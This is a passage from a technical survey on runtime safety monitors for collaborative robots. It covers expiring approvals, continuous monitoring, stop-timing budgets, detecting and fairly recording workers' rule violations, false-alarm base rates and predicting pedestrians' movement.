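
D'Agati and colleagues point out that the zeros follow from the design. The other rates depend on when the experimenters pressed pause, so the length of the unprotected interval is more useful to designers. In the container configuration, the check missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission. On a local wireless network, it missed at least half of those made at 20 to 40 milliseconds. On the wide-area network, it missed at least half from 160 milliseconds up to 200 milliseconds, the longest delay tested.

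Another test used OpenPLC, a program that turns an ordinary computer into an industrial controller. About one in six unchecked commands took effect on a paused line, and again none did with either kind of check. All the controllers in the study were software without physical inputs or outputs, so the checks still need a trial on a real conveyor.

XAIR needs little computing power. On one core of an embedded board, it validated 148 to 168 intents per second, with a median time of about 6 milliseconds each. A bench robot that requests a few actions per second would use a small fraction of that capacity.

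#### What the version should cover

A version check can also refuse valid commands. If updates that advance the version arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and Δ is the time in seconds between approval and the final comparison, the probability of a needless refusal is about 1 − e^(−λΔ). With 20 updates per second and a gap of 10 milliseconds, the probability is about 18%.

In the container configuration, a single version for the whole factory made XAIR refuse 12% of valid commands at 20 unrelated updates per second and 64% at 100. A version that covered only the values named in the preconditions avoided these refusals. But with this version, XAIR refused 37% of valid commands when a pressure reading changed constantly while staying below its limit. Advancing the version only when a precondition changed from true to false or back solved this problem.

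The handover rule would need the same solution. The scanner's estimate of the worker's position changes slightly with every reading, even when the worker stands still. The version should advance only when the worker arrives at the handover point or leaves it.

Even then, no controller determines where the worker is. The scanner can only report where the worker was at the last reading, and the worker can move after that. For rules about people, the monitor therefore has to limit how long it relies on an approval and keep checking after the robot starts to move.

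### Approvals that expire

A fixed time limit is either too short for a worker who is sitting at the far end of the hall or too long for one who is walking towards the robot. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, propose the Freshness-Bounded Shield, which calculates a limit for each approval. It divides the distance from the rule's threshold by the recent rate of change:

`δ = min(δ_max, max(m, 0) / max(vol, ε))`

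`vol_now = 0.1 × |latest change| + 0.9 × vol_before`

Here *m* is the safety margin, *vol* is a running average of how much the measured value changes per step, and δ is the number of steps the approval lasts. The cap δ_max and the small constant ε prevent an approval from lasting indefinitely when nothing changes. The shield measures age from the observation, so age includes the time the approver takes to decide.

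Suppose the robot plans to start driving at 1.5 metres per second, which Negri's limits allow only while the worker is more than two metres away. The worker is at 2.6 metres, and the distance has recently changed by an average of 0.1 metres per reading, with ten readings per second. The 0.6-metre margin therefore keeps the approval valid for six readings, or 0.6 seconds. If the command is ready after 0.8 seconds, the shield blocks it and the robot carries out its fallback action.

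#### The tests

Shraga and colleagues tested the shield in five simulated systems, none of them a robot. They scored it by its *approval-expiry rate*. Among actions that were admissible at the check and that the method let through, this is the share that had become inadmissible by the time they were used, eight simulator steps later.

| Simulated system | Expired without the shield | Expired with the shield |
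|---|---|---|
| Wireless sensor network that adjusts its links | 24.0% | 0% |
| Tuning of a simulator for cloud computing | 24.7% | 0% |
| Online marketplace that repairs its own software | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Image recognition that switches models under load | 6.8% | 0% |
| Distribution of jobs among computers | 3.4% | 0.6% |

The rates fell from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. A shield could achieve this by refusing most actions, so its effect on performance matters as much. Shraga and colleagues measured that effect only in the sensor network, where the average reward was −960 with or without the shield. A fixed time limit lowered the reward to −1,200. Eight steps represent different lengths of time in different simulators, so the rates do not correspond to a fixed time in seconds.

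The approvals in this experiment came from a fixed program that was always right at the time of the check. In a separate test, four language models judged actions in the sensor network, and 11.5% to 36.8% of the actions they approved were inadmissible eight steps later. Those figures include both wrong approvals and expired ones, so they cannot be compared with the rates in the table. Nobody has tested the shield together with a language model.

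The running average is a weakness near people because it responds slowly to sudden movement. If a worker who has been standing still sets off at 1.6 metres per second, the distance changes by 0.16 metres per reading, but the average rises only to about 0.016 metres after the first reading. With 0.6 metres of margin left, the formula would keep the approval valid for 37 readings unless the cap were lower, but the worker would cross the limit within four. Shraga and colleagues describe the shield as a heuristic without a safety guarantee for this reason, and they note that a known maximum rate of change would give a safe limit. At the bench, the monitor should divide the remaining margin by 0.16 metres, the fastest plausible change per reading, which gives three readings.

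### Checking while the robot acts

An approval can also expire partway through an action. If a handover takes five seconds, the worker can turn away after the arm starts to extend. The monitor then has to detect the change and either cancel the handover through ROS 2 or stop the arm directly.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared one-time checks with continuous monitoring on a simulated mobile robot with an arm. Their system checks each request, watches the action, and starts a recovery procedure if something goes wrong. The five alternatives were a robot without a monitor, fixed rules, checks built into each skill, and imitations of two published filters, RoboGuard and AutoRT. AutoRT screens robots' tasks against a written "constitution".

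Each method went through 1,000 trials. In half of them, the robot requested a forbidden action. In the others, a permitted action went wrong later, for example because the arm used too much force or a person came close.

| Method | Forbidden requests blocked | Later violations detected | Unsafe actions that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed rules before the action | 59.5% | 0% | 100% |
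| Checks built into each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Qin and colleagues' system | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% |

The filters scored zero on later violations because they do nothing once an action has begun, and the same would be true on any real robot. The 61.3% detection rate is much weaker evidence about real robots, because Qin and colleagues set the probability of detection themselves. They used 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% depending on the environment, an average of 60%, so the result mostly reflects their settings. When they raised the probability to 100%, detection rose to 96.4% and no unsafe action continued, but they did not report how many false stops such a sensitive monitor would cause.

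The system detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, the violation that matters most at the bench. It looked for people only when its settings described a shared workspace. A bench monitor should never switch off this check. Qin and colleagues have not tested their system on a real robot, where noisy sensors and delayed messages would make detection harder.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

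Even a monitor that runs continuously acts late if it responds only after a violation. ProbGuard and Predictive Varanus are two attempts to provide earlier warning.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk from recordings of earlier runs. Designers first choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of facts is a state, and ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another. In recordings of a household robot, 31 of 184 transitions from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "stove on", or about 17%. From these probabilities, ProbGuard calculates the chance that the robot will never reach an unsafe state, such as being away from a lit stove for too long. If that chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard warns the planner or halts the robot.

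In seven driving-simulator scenarios, the monitor with a 30% threshold raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. At 70%, the longest warning grew to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so the extra time has little practical value.

In simulated household tasks, the robot behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs without ProbGuard and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Halting it whenever the chance of staying safe fell below 90% reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but it also reduced task completion to 10.4%. Sending the planner a warning at the same threshold resulted in 14.1% unsafe runs and 47.7% task completion. Wang and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs, but they calculated that a statistical guarantee for the driving scenarios would take between 185 and 1,016 runs.

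*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a model of correct behaviour that engineers wrote when they designed the robot. The monitor first checks that each event fits the model, then examines every continuation the model still allows. If all of them break a rule, a violation is inevitable and the monitor reports it immediately. If only some do, the monitor does not yet give a verdict.

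The test used event traces from a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear store. In the model, the rover must turn back after a high radiation reading, so two events before the rover aborted its mission, the monitor could report that the rover would not complete it. On a normal run, the monitor confirmed eight events before the end that the rover had covered every inspection point. These checks took 1.84 milliseconds per event, but checks on a densely connected test model with 200 states took about 0.7 seconds, which is too slow for a moving arm.

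The predictions of Ferrando and colleagues hold only while the robot follows the model. They suit the robot's own sequence of tasks, where the monitor could report early that a part will miss its deadline, but workers follow no such model. ProbGuard could estimate from recordings how often workers near the marked zone step into it, but a worker may still step in when the estimated probability is low. Prediction can make the robot slow down earlier, but the monitor must still be able to stop it in time without advance warning.

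### The timing budget

Whether it can do so depends on a sum:

`T_sensing + T_checking + T_communication + T_stopping < T_harm`

Ding and colleagues draw up such a budget for their robot cell, with separate entries for the light curtain, the safety controller's input and scan, the wireless link, reception on the robot and the stop itself. They also mark whether each figure is from a data sheet, a setting or a measurement. This is worth copying, because readers can easily mistake a typical value from a data sheet for a measured worst case.

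For the marked-zone rule, suppose the edge of the zone is 0.8 metres beyond the arm's furthest reach. A worker who walks in at 1.6 metres per second could touch the arm after 0.5 seconds. The budget might look like this:

| Part | Longest time |
|---|---|
| The scanner detects the worker | 0.08 s |
| The monitor checks the rule | 0.01 s |
| The stop command reaches the arm | 0.05 s |
| The arm comes to a halt | 0.30 s |
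| **Total** | **0.44 s** |

This leaves 0.06 seconds, before the allowances that the separation-distance formula adds for measurement errors and an outstretched hand. If ProbGuard took over the check, calculating a new probability would take too long, at about 0.43 seconds, although looking up a stored result takes less than 0.05. A language model that needs a second is too slow to be part of this chain, but it can help approve the task beforehand, as long as the stop does not have to wait for it.

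The communication entry must cover a broken connection as well as a slow one. In the cell built by Ding and colleagues, the robot stops if no valid message arrives within a set time. If the link fails just as the worker steps into the zone, the arm begins to stop only when that time runs out. A timeout of 0.2 seconds would raise the total at the bench to 0.59 seconds, even if messages normally arrive within 0.05 seconds.

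The stopping time depends on the robot and its load. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* uses 0.08 seconds for the controller's reaction and 0.15 seconds for stopping a small UR5 arm at medium speed. It assumes that people approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. A person moving at that speed covers 18 centimetres before the arm stops, and one walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 37 centimetres.

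If the total is too long, the designers can shorten one of its parts, slow the arm so it stops sooner, or move the edge of the zone outwards. With the 0.2-second timeout, the edge would have to move at least 15 centimetres.

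## Detecting when a person breaks a rule

To stop the arm in time, the monitor only has to detect that somebody is in the marked zone. It needs more evidence to conclude that this person has broken the marked-zone rule. A *human violation* is an observed act or omission that breaks a rule the monitor holds for people. Finding one takes five steps:

1. Detect the person. A trolley can also cross the line.
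2. Establish the person's role or permission if the rule depends on it. A technician with a maintenance permit may be allowed in when the worker is not.
3. Recognise the act. Stepping over the line counts, but leaning across it may not.
4. Check the rule's conditions. The arm must have been moving, and it must have started before the person came in.
5. Allow for exceptions. The person may have gone in to press an emergency stop.

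Errors accumulate across the five steps. If each step were right 98% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would be right in only about 90% of cases.

The difficult step depends on the rule. For the restart rule, it is identifying the person at the button, which a floor scanner cannot do. A badge reader can, unless the person has borrowed someone else's badge. If a worker fails to return a torque wrench by the deadline, there is no act to recognise, so the monitor needs a reliable way to detect that the wrench is still missing.

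### Recognising people and what they do

The first step is to locate the person. *Perception-based Runtime Monitoring and Verification for Human-Robot Construction Systems*, by Pramanik, Choi and colleagues, describes how a robot can do this with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in the picture. An image-recognition program finds a person. The software then removes the floor and background from the camera's cloud of points, projects the rest onto the ground, groups neighbouring points and takes the centre of the group as the worker's position. Because the robot is moving too, the software converts earlier positions to the robot's current viewpoint before comparing them.

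Finding the person takes 0.22 seconds, and locating them takes another 0.30. In those 0.52 seconds, a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 83 centimetres, slightly more than the distance from the edge of the marked zone to the arm's reach. A faster floor scanner should therefore trigger the stop at the bench, and the camera can help establish what the person did.

*MonitorVLM* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recognises acts using a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, trained on surveillance video from mines. A filter selects the five most relevant of 40 safety rules, and the model checks three frames, taken one second apart, for violations of those five. A single frame often cannot show whether a worker is jumping down or a conveyor is running, and using three frames instead of one increased the share of violations found by 7.7 percentage points. Each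 case took 17.6 seconds on eight powerful graphics processors, so the system suits recordings. People review the cases it flags.

Poor lighting accounted for 43% of the system's errors, the camera's viewpoint for 25% and heavy occlusion for 23%. Another model had drafted the training labels, and safety experts corrected 31% of them, including one that described a smoking worker as using a phone.

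Distance makes such mistakes more likely. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *AVA-VLM* that a model should look more closely at a distant worker before answering. Their model starts with a coarse image of a construction site and requests a detailed section only if needed. For distant workers without the required protective equipment, its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rose from 16.0 to 63.6 out of 100. Despite this large improvement, the model still makes too many errors to support a verdict about a particular person.

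A model can also judge a scene by how dangerous it looks, without checking the fact that makes it dangerous. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), one model detected 93% of the real hazards near construction machines but recognised only 11% of the safe scenes as safe, because it flagged almost every worker near a machine. A test for the bench should therefore include pairs of pictures that differ only in the relevant fact, such as the same worker just inside and just outside the line.

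Results from a real site are more encouraging. During a four-month deployment with ten cameras, *MonitorVLM-v2* (2026) found 89 confirmed violations, while inspectors found 32. Part of the difference is that the cameras ran all day, while the inspectors covered 18 hours. The system was right in all 18 cases of phone use and all 12 of missing helmets. Most of its errors involved handrails, climbing on railings and actions that looked distorted from far away. Stepping over a line on the floor is more like these cases than like a missing helmet.

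### Breaches, accidents and faulty rules

Even a correct detection doesn't show why the person broke the rule. *OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal vocabulary for this. A person's role sets an expectation, and behaviour that contradicts it is a *deviation*. The paper draws on psychologist James Reason's distinction between slips (doing something incorrectly), lapses (forgetting something), mistakes (planning or judging wrongly) and deliberate violations, such as shortcuts. A monitor cannot observe intent, so its verdict "violated" covers all four.

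At the marked zone, the same alarm can have very different causes:

| Cause | Example | Did the worker break the rule? | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The worker walks through to save time | Yes | A clear aisle was available |
| Accident | The worker trips and falls across the line | Yes, but not on purpose | A sudden change in height or speed |
| Emergency response | The worker pulls a colleague away from the arm | Not if the rule has an exception for this | Someone else was in the zone, or an alarm was sounding |
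| Sensor error | The scanner mistakes a reflection for a leg | No | A different kind of sensor detects nothing |
| Badly written rule | The only way to the fire exit crosses the zone | Yes, but the rule needs changing | Many people cross at the same place |

Designers cannot list every exception in advance. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, therefore argues for detecting some violations instead of making them impossible. Her example is a smart home that locks the windows while the air conditioner is on, which is unsafe if the designer has overlooked a reason to open one. A locked gate around the marked zone could likewise keep out a rescuer.

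### Reconstructing actions that no sensor observed

Sensors rarely cover a whole workplace. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) shows how a monitor can sometimes work out what happened where there are no sensors. Its example has three robots in a building with six offices, A to F. No robot may enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only the corridors A–B, B–C and B–F.

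At the start, robot 1 is in A, robot 2 in D and robot 3 in E. All three then move, and the cameras show only robot 1 going from A to B. In the next step, they show robot 3 going from A to B. The monitor can draw two conclusions:

- Robot 3 must have been in A, so it must have gone there from E in the first step. Robot 1 occupied A at the start of that step, so robot 3 broke the rule. This is an *identified* violation because the monitor has worked out the exact action.
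- Robot 2 could go from D only to A or E, and both were occupied. It broke the rule either way. This is a *discovered* violation because the monitor cannot tell which forbidden action the robot took.

A monitor that used only the observed movements would find neither violation.

Criado and Such offer two versions of the method. Full reconstruction lists every combination of unseen actions that fits the observations and keeps the actions that appear in all of them. The number of combinations grows too fast for large systems. Approximate reconstruction lists the possible actions of each robot separately. If only one is possible, the monitor adds it to the known facts and repeats the search. If several are possible and all are forbidden, it reports a discovered violation.

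In simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, the approximate version found considerably more violations than observation alone:

| Corridors with cameras | Found by observation alone | Identified with reconstruction | Also discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

In small buildings with cameras in 40% of the corridors, full reconstruction found 68% of the violations, while observation alone found 32%. The approximate version performed almost as well as full reconstruction, identifying 67% and discovering another 5%. Full reconstruction did better when several rules and actions interacted.

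The method assumes that the monitor knows every possible action and that its observations, though incomplete, are correct. These assumptions are harder to meet with people. Suppose a worker can walk from the bench to the parts rack either along the aisle, which a camera covers, or through the marked zone, where a trolley blocks the scanner. The worker reaches the rack eight seconds after leaving the bench, and the camera detects nobody in the aisle. If the arm was moving the whole time, the worker must have broken the rule. If the arm paused for three seconds, the worker may have crossed during the pause, so the verdict stays "not yet known".

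But if the camera missed the worker in the aisle, the reconstruction falsely shows that the worker broke a rule. The worker may also have climbed over the conveyor, a route the designers never considered. A reconstructed violation is a good reason to check the sensors or move the trolley, but it is weak evidence against a person.

Another approach is to estimate the probability that a rule was followed. According to *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026), Stoller and colleagues did this for a program, using a statistical model of it to fill gaps in its trace. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) also allows for uncertain times and measurements. Both methods need a good model of the system, and engineers rarely have one for a person.

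The choice of sensors can matter more than the method. In Criado's smart home, one rule forbids opening a window while the air conditioner is on, and two others forbid changing the thermostat. A window sensor costs 1 and a sensor for the air conditioner and thermostat costs 5, so a budget of 5 cannot cover both. The window sensor alone could never confirm a violation, because the monitor would not know whether the air conditioner was on. The other sensor would detect every violation of the two thermostat rules. Similarly, a monitor with a camera on the marked zone cannot determine whether a person broke the rule unless it also receives the arm's status.

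### Replacing a rule with one the monitor can check

If better sensors are too expensive, designers can change the rule the monitor applies. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, explain how to choose the best replacement. In their example, the speed limit on a stretch of road is 60 miles per hour, and cars can travel only at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70.

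A car recorded at "more than 70" is certainly speeding, but one recorded at "70 or less" may or may not be. The best replacement rule therefore forbids speeds above 70. The monitor misses every car at 70 but never flags a driver who kept to the limit. Alechina and colleagues accept missed violations so that nobody is "punished unfairly".

The general method uses two versions of each condition. The strict version, φ⁻, is true only when the observations guarantee that φ is true. The generous version, φ⁺, is true whenever the observations leave φ possible. If *c* is the condition that activates a rule, φ the act and *d* the point at which the rule ends, the replacements are:

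| Rule | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | (*c*, P(φ), *d*) | (*c*⁻, P(φ⁻), *d*⁺) |
| Obligation | (*c*, O(φ), *d*) | (*c*⁻, O(φ⁺), *d*⁻) |

The monitor resolves each uncertainty in the person's favour. It reports a broken prohibition only if the rule certainly applied and the forbidden act certainly took place, and it treats the rule as over as soon as it may have ended. It treats an obligation, such as returning the wrench by noon, as met if the wrench may be back in its place. Alechina and colleagues prove that no other replacement of this kind detects more violations without accusing someone who complied. Finding the replacement can take exponentially long for large sets of rules, but this hardly matters for the four rules at the bench.

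Suppose the scanner reports only which half-metre strip of floor a person is in, and the edge of the marked zone runs through the middle of one strip. The scanner can't show which side of the edge a person in that strip is on. The monitor should use φ⁻ to report a violation, counting only the strips entirely inside the zone, and φ⁺ to stop the arm, counting the strip on the edge as well. The line on the floor can stay where it is, since the worker still needs to know where the danger starts.

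### Predicting where workers will walk

The monitor can also act before anyone breaks a rule. Pramanik and colleagues tested this in a simulation of an apartment under construction, where a small wheeled robot delivered materials while workers walked around. The robot had to stay at least 1.25 metres away from them.

A *Kalman filter*, which combines noisy measurements with a simple model of motion, predicts the worker's next six positions. The monitor then calculates the safety margin:

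`margin = smallest predicted distance − 1.25 m`

If the predicted distances fall from 2.0 to 1.0 metres, the margin is −0.25 metres. The robot then stops, turns away and continues. If the worker is approaching head-on, the robot instead stops and gives up the delivery.

When the worker is close or the margin is too uncertain, a second calculation estimates the probability of a collision. It represents the robot and the worker as boxes, with a bell-shaped probability distribution for each position. For the robot, it calculates the next position from the current position (*x*, *y*), speed *v*, direction γ and time step Δ*t*:

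`x_next = x + v cos(γ) Δt`

`y_next = y + v sin(γ) Δt`

The Kalman filter moves the worker's box forward. At each step, the program finds where the boxes overlap and calculates the probability that the robot is in that region. In one encounter, the results were:

| Step ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision probability | 0.9% | 2.8% | 15.2% | 36.5% | 76.3% | 96.8% |

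The worker's box is based on a width and depth of 1.79 metres, far more space than a person takes up, so these figures probably overstate the risk of contact. The probability can also be high when the worker hasn't broken a rule, for example when the robot drives towards someone who is standing where they should be.

The robot needed much longer when it met more workers:

| Destination | One worker | Two workers | Three workers |
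|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom 1 | 27.65 s | 60.90 s | 107.79 s |
| Bathroom | 36.84 s | 74.14 s | Not reached |
| Living room | 69.14 s | 80.33 s | 115.87 s |
| Bedroom 2 | 45.87 s | 90.62 s | 121.31 s |
| Fitting room | 33.82 s | 94.27 s | Not reached |

For Bedroom 2, the time rose by 164%, from 45.87 seconds with one worker to 121.31 with three. *Vision-based Runtime Monitoring for Human-Construction Robot Systems*, an earlier account by Pramanik, Kim and Tran, gives the same two times but describes a robot that stops and waits for two or three seconds instead of turning away. So it is unclear how much of the delay came from waiting and how much from detours.

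No simulated run broke the distance rule, but the smallest margin was 0.0003 metres, while the typical prediction error was 0.20 to 0.27 metres. On a real site, errors of that size could easily have put the robot too close. The simulation is stronger evidence of the drawbacks of caution than of safety.

### Why most alarms can be false

Alarms about rare events are often wrong, even if the detector is good. Suppose the monitor at the bench divides the day's recordings into short observation windows. In 10,000 windows, somebody really enters the marked zone five times. The detector catches 95% of real entries and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of the other windows:

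- Real alarms: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- False alarms: 9,995 × 0.005 ≈ 50
- Share of alarms that are real: 4.75 / (4.75 + 50) ≈ 9%

About ten out of eleven alarms are false because windows without an entry far outnumber windows with one. For 90% of alarms to be real, the detector could raise a false alarm in only about one in 19,000 of the windows without an entry. Doctors face this problem when they screen for rare diseases, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to predictions of violent crime.

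A test with many violations hides this problem. MonitorVLM, the system for mines, was right in 93% of the cases it flagged, but 69% of its test samples contained violations. It flagged 95 of the 633 samples without one, or 15%. With the same error rates and five violations in 10,000 windows, it would raise about 1,500 false alarms and fewer than five correct ones.

#### Looking twice

The monitor can require two detections before it raises an alarm. If the errors in the two readings are independent, false alarms almost disappear. But suppose half of them come from a reflection on the floor that is still there at the second reading:

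| Evidence required | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detection | 4.75 | 50 | 9% |
| Two detections with independent errors | 4.5 | 0.25 | 95% |
| Two detections, half of the false alarms with a lasting cause | 4.5 | 25 | 15% |

Repeating a reading from the same position does not remove an error caused by a reflection. *The missing link* (2021), on self-driving cars, explains that errors from rain or snow may be independent from one frame to the next, but an oncoming car with a reflective surface causes the same error in frame after frame. Calculations that treat frames as independent, as *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) does, can therefore make repeated detections look more reliable than they are. Adding a sensor that reflections do not affect, such as a pressure mat, helps more than taking more readings with the first one.

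Missed detections can persist too. In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), long gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. If the scanner misses the worker in one reading out of 20, the next reading will usually correct the error, but if a trolley blocks its view of the worker for a whole second, the worker can reach the arm.

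Checking that a detection repeats also takes time. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) treats a false object as persistent if it appears in at least 10 of 15 frames, a window of half a second at 30 frames per second. Ten frames take a third of a second, during which a walking worker covers about half a metre. The timing budget for the marked zone left only 0.06 seconds spare, so the arm cannot wait for ten frames before it starts to brake.

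### Evidence for slowing down and evidence for blame

How much evidence the monitor needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that someone is in the zone. Slowing down is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected cost of a needless delay:

`p × harm > (1 − p) × delay`

If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as the delay, the robot should slow down whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. In the example, *p* is 0.05% without an alarm, so the robot can work at normal speed. One alarm raises *p* to 9%, so the robot should slow down.

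Whether to report the worker depends on how much worse a false accusation is than a missed violation. If it is ten times as bad, *p* has to be above 91%. One alarm falls well short of that, and two alarms that may share a cause are not enough either. Two independent detections would give a 95% probability that somebody entered the zone, but the monitor would still have to establish who it was, whether the arm was moving and whether an exception applied.

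The exact ratios are a matter of judgement, but the two thresholds differ greatly under any plausible choice. A needless slowdown wastes a few seconds, while a false alarm about a person can do more lasting damage. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) warns that false alarms about airline passengers may harm their rights to privacy, non-discrimination and a fair legal remedy. A worker at the bench could lose a bonus or a job over a false report.

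Slowing down on weak evidence need not delay a full stop. If the arm brakes at a constant rate and needs 0.30 seconds to halt, it reaches half speed after 0.15 seconds. A second scanner reading takes 0.08 seconds, so it arrives while the arm is still braking. If that reading confirms the entry, the arm keeps braking and halts as early as if it had been commanded to stop at the first reading. If the second reading is clear, the arm should stay slow until several more are clear, because the scanner also misses real people.

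If the robot slows down for every reflection, people may start to ignore its warnings or switch them off. The designers should therefore remove lasting causes of false alarms, for example by covering a shiny patch of floor, instead of raising the threshold for slowing down.

A report should name a worker only if two different kinds of sensor agree, the identification is reliable, the arm's movement was recorded and the worker has had a chance to explain. If the identification is missing, the monitor can report that somebody probably entered the zone at 10:42, but it should not guess who.

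## Recording human violations and using them in planning

When the monitor at the bench finds that somebody has probably broken a rule, it can store a *violation record* with the evidence, the time and the robot's response. The planner can use this record within a second to make the robot more careful. People may also use it weeks later to investigate an accident, move a badly placed line or discipline a worker. These uses need different details and justify keeping the record for different lengths of time.

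### What a record contains

Suppose a worker steps into the marked zone at 10:42 while the arm is moving. A floor scanner and a pressure mat both detect the step, but nothing at the zone can identify the worker. The record might look like this:

| Field | What belongs in it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and version | The exact rule the monitor applied | Marked-zone rule, version 3 |
| Time | Start and end of the event | Entry detected at 10:42:07.38, exit at 10:42:11.20 |
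| Observed facts | Sensor readings without interpretation | Scanner: person-sized object 0.1 m inside the line. Mat: weight detected. Arm: moving since 10:42:01 |
| Confidence | A separate figure for each conclusion | Somebody entered: 95%. Identity: not established |
| Possible exception | Exceptions the monitor ruled out, and those it could not check | No emergency stop, no maintenance permit. Helping a colleague: not known |
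| Robot state | Position, speed and load | Base parked, arm extending at 0.4 m/s, gripper holding a bracket |
| Response | Each command and when it took effect | Stop command at 10:42:07.39, arm at rest at 10:42:07.74, spoken warning |
| Expiry | When the planner stops using the record, and when the system deletes it | Planner: 11:12. Storage: 30 days |
| Later correction | Who added what, and when | 14:20, supervisor: a trolley blocked the aisle and there was no other route |

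The version matters because somebody may redraw the zone next week, and an investigator would then need to know where the line was at 10:42. The observed facts should include only what the sensors measured. "Took a shortcut" would be a guess about the worker's reasons, and here it would have been wrong.

Each conclusion in a violation record needs its own confidence figure. Otherwise, someone who sees a single figure of 95% and compares the record with the shift roster may assume that the figure also applies to the worker's identity.

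The log should keep the original entry beside any correction, because the original explains why the robot worked more cautiously until 11:12. The planner should also receive the correction. If the supervisor had found at 10:50 that a falling toolbox had triggered both sensors, the planner could have returned to normal immediately.

### What the planner should change

A planner relies on assumptions about people, for example that they stay out of the marked zone while the arm moves and walk no faster than 1.6 metres per second. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) separates *descriptive* expectations, which are predictions, from *normative* ones, which entitle people to object when somebody fails to meet them. After 10:42, the planner should stop predicting that people will stay out of the zone, but the rule that they must stay out still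 applies.

The planner has several possible responses, which it can combine:

| Response | When it makes sense | Example at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw an assumption | Somebody did what the planner had ruled out | Plan arm movements as if the worker may enter the zone again |
| Add a margin | Somebody moved faster or came closer than expected | Assume a higher walking speed |
| Choose another task | The extra caution makes the current task too slow | Fetch the next parts until the aisle is clear |
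| Warn | The person may not have noticed the danger | Sound a tone before the arm moves |
| Ask | The reason would change the plan | "Is the aisle blocked?" |
| Alert the supervisor | The problem recurs, or only a supervisor can solve it | Report the third crossing at the same place in one shift |

The response should match the assumption that failed. A worker who strolls into the zone has given the planner no reason to expect faster walking. But suppose the scanner measures a worker hurrying past at 2.0 metres per second, and the designers add 0.5 in case the worker speeds up. The protective separation distance from the earlier example then changes as follows:

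| | Assumed speed 1.6 m/s | Assumed speed 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the person covers in 0.4 s | 0.64 m | 1.00 m |
| Distance the robot covers before it stops | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Intrusion and measurement errors | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| **Protective separation distance** | **1.19 m** | **1.55 m** |

With the worker 1.2 metres away, the robot could previously move at 1.0 metre per second, but it now has to slow to about 0.68. The monitor must also use the worker's higher speed, since a faulty planner might ignore it. The monitor's violation reports also make the planner more dependent on the monitor, so they should contain only what the planner needs.

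The planner doesn't need the worker's name, because the scanner can follow them as "person 17". The planner can apply the extra margin to that person until the scanner loses track of them. After that, the robot has to treat everyone nearby with the same caution until the record expires. The 30 minutes in the example are a rough guess at how long a trolley blocks an aisle. It would be better to end the precaution when somebody reports that the trolley has gone.

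### Set-based prediction in automated driving

Automated cars face the same problem on a larger scale. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) translated German rules for dual carriageways into logic, compared them with recorded traffic, and found that drivers broke them to varying extents. An automated car would be unsafe if it relied on everyone obeying the rules perfectly, but it could hardly move if it allowed for every physically possible manoeuvre by everyone around it.

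*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) proposes a compromise in which software calculates every place another road user could reach while obeying the rules, and the automated car may follow only a path that avoids all these places. If the software detects a road user breaking a rule, it stops applying that rule when predicting where that road user could go.

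For a pedestrian at position *p* with velocity *v* and a maximum acceleration of *a*, the possible positions after *t* seconds form a circle:

`centre = p + v × t`

`radius = ½ × a × t²`

The software then enlarges the circle to allow for the pedestrian's size and for measurement errors. Koschi and Althoff normally set *a* to 1 metre per second squared. Someone walking at 1 metre per second will therefore be 1 metre further on after one second, give or take half a metre. After two seconds, the margin is 2 metres, although an assumed top speed of 2 metres per second rules out part of that circle.

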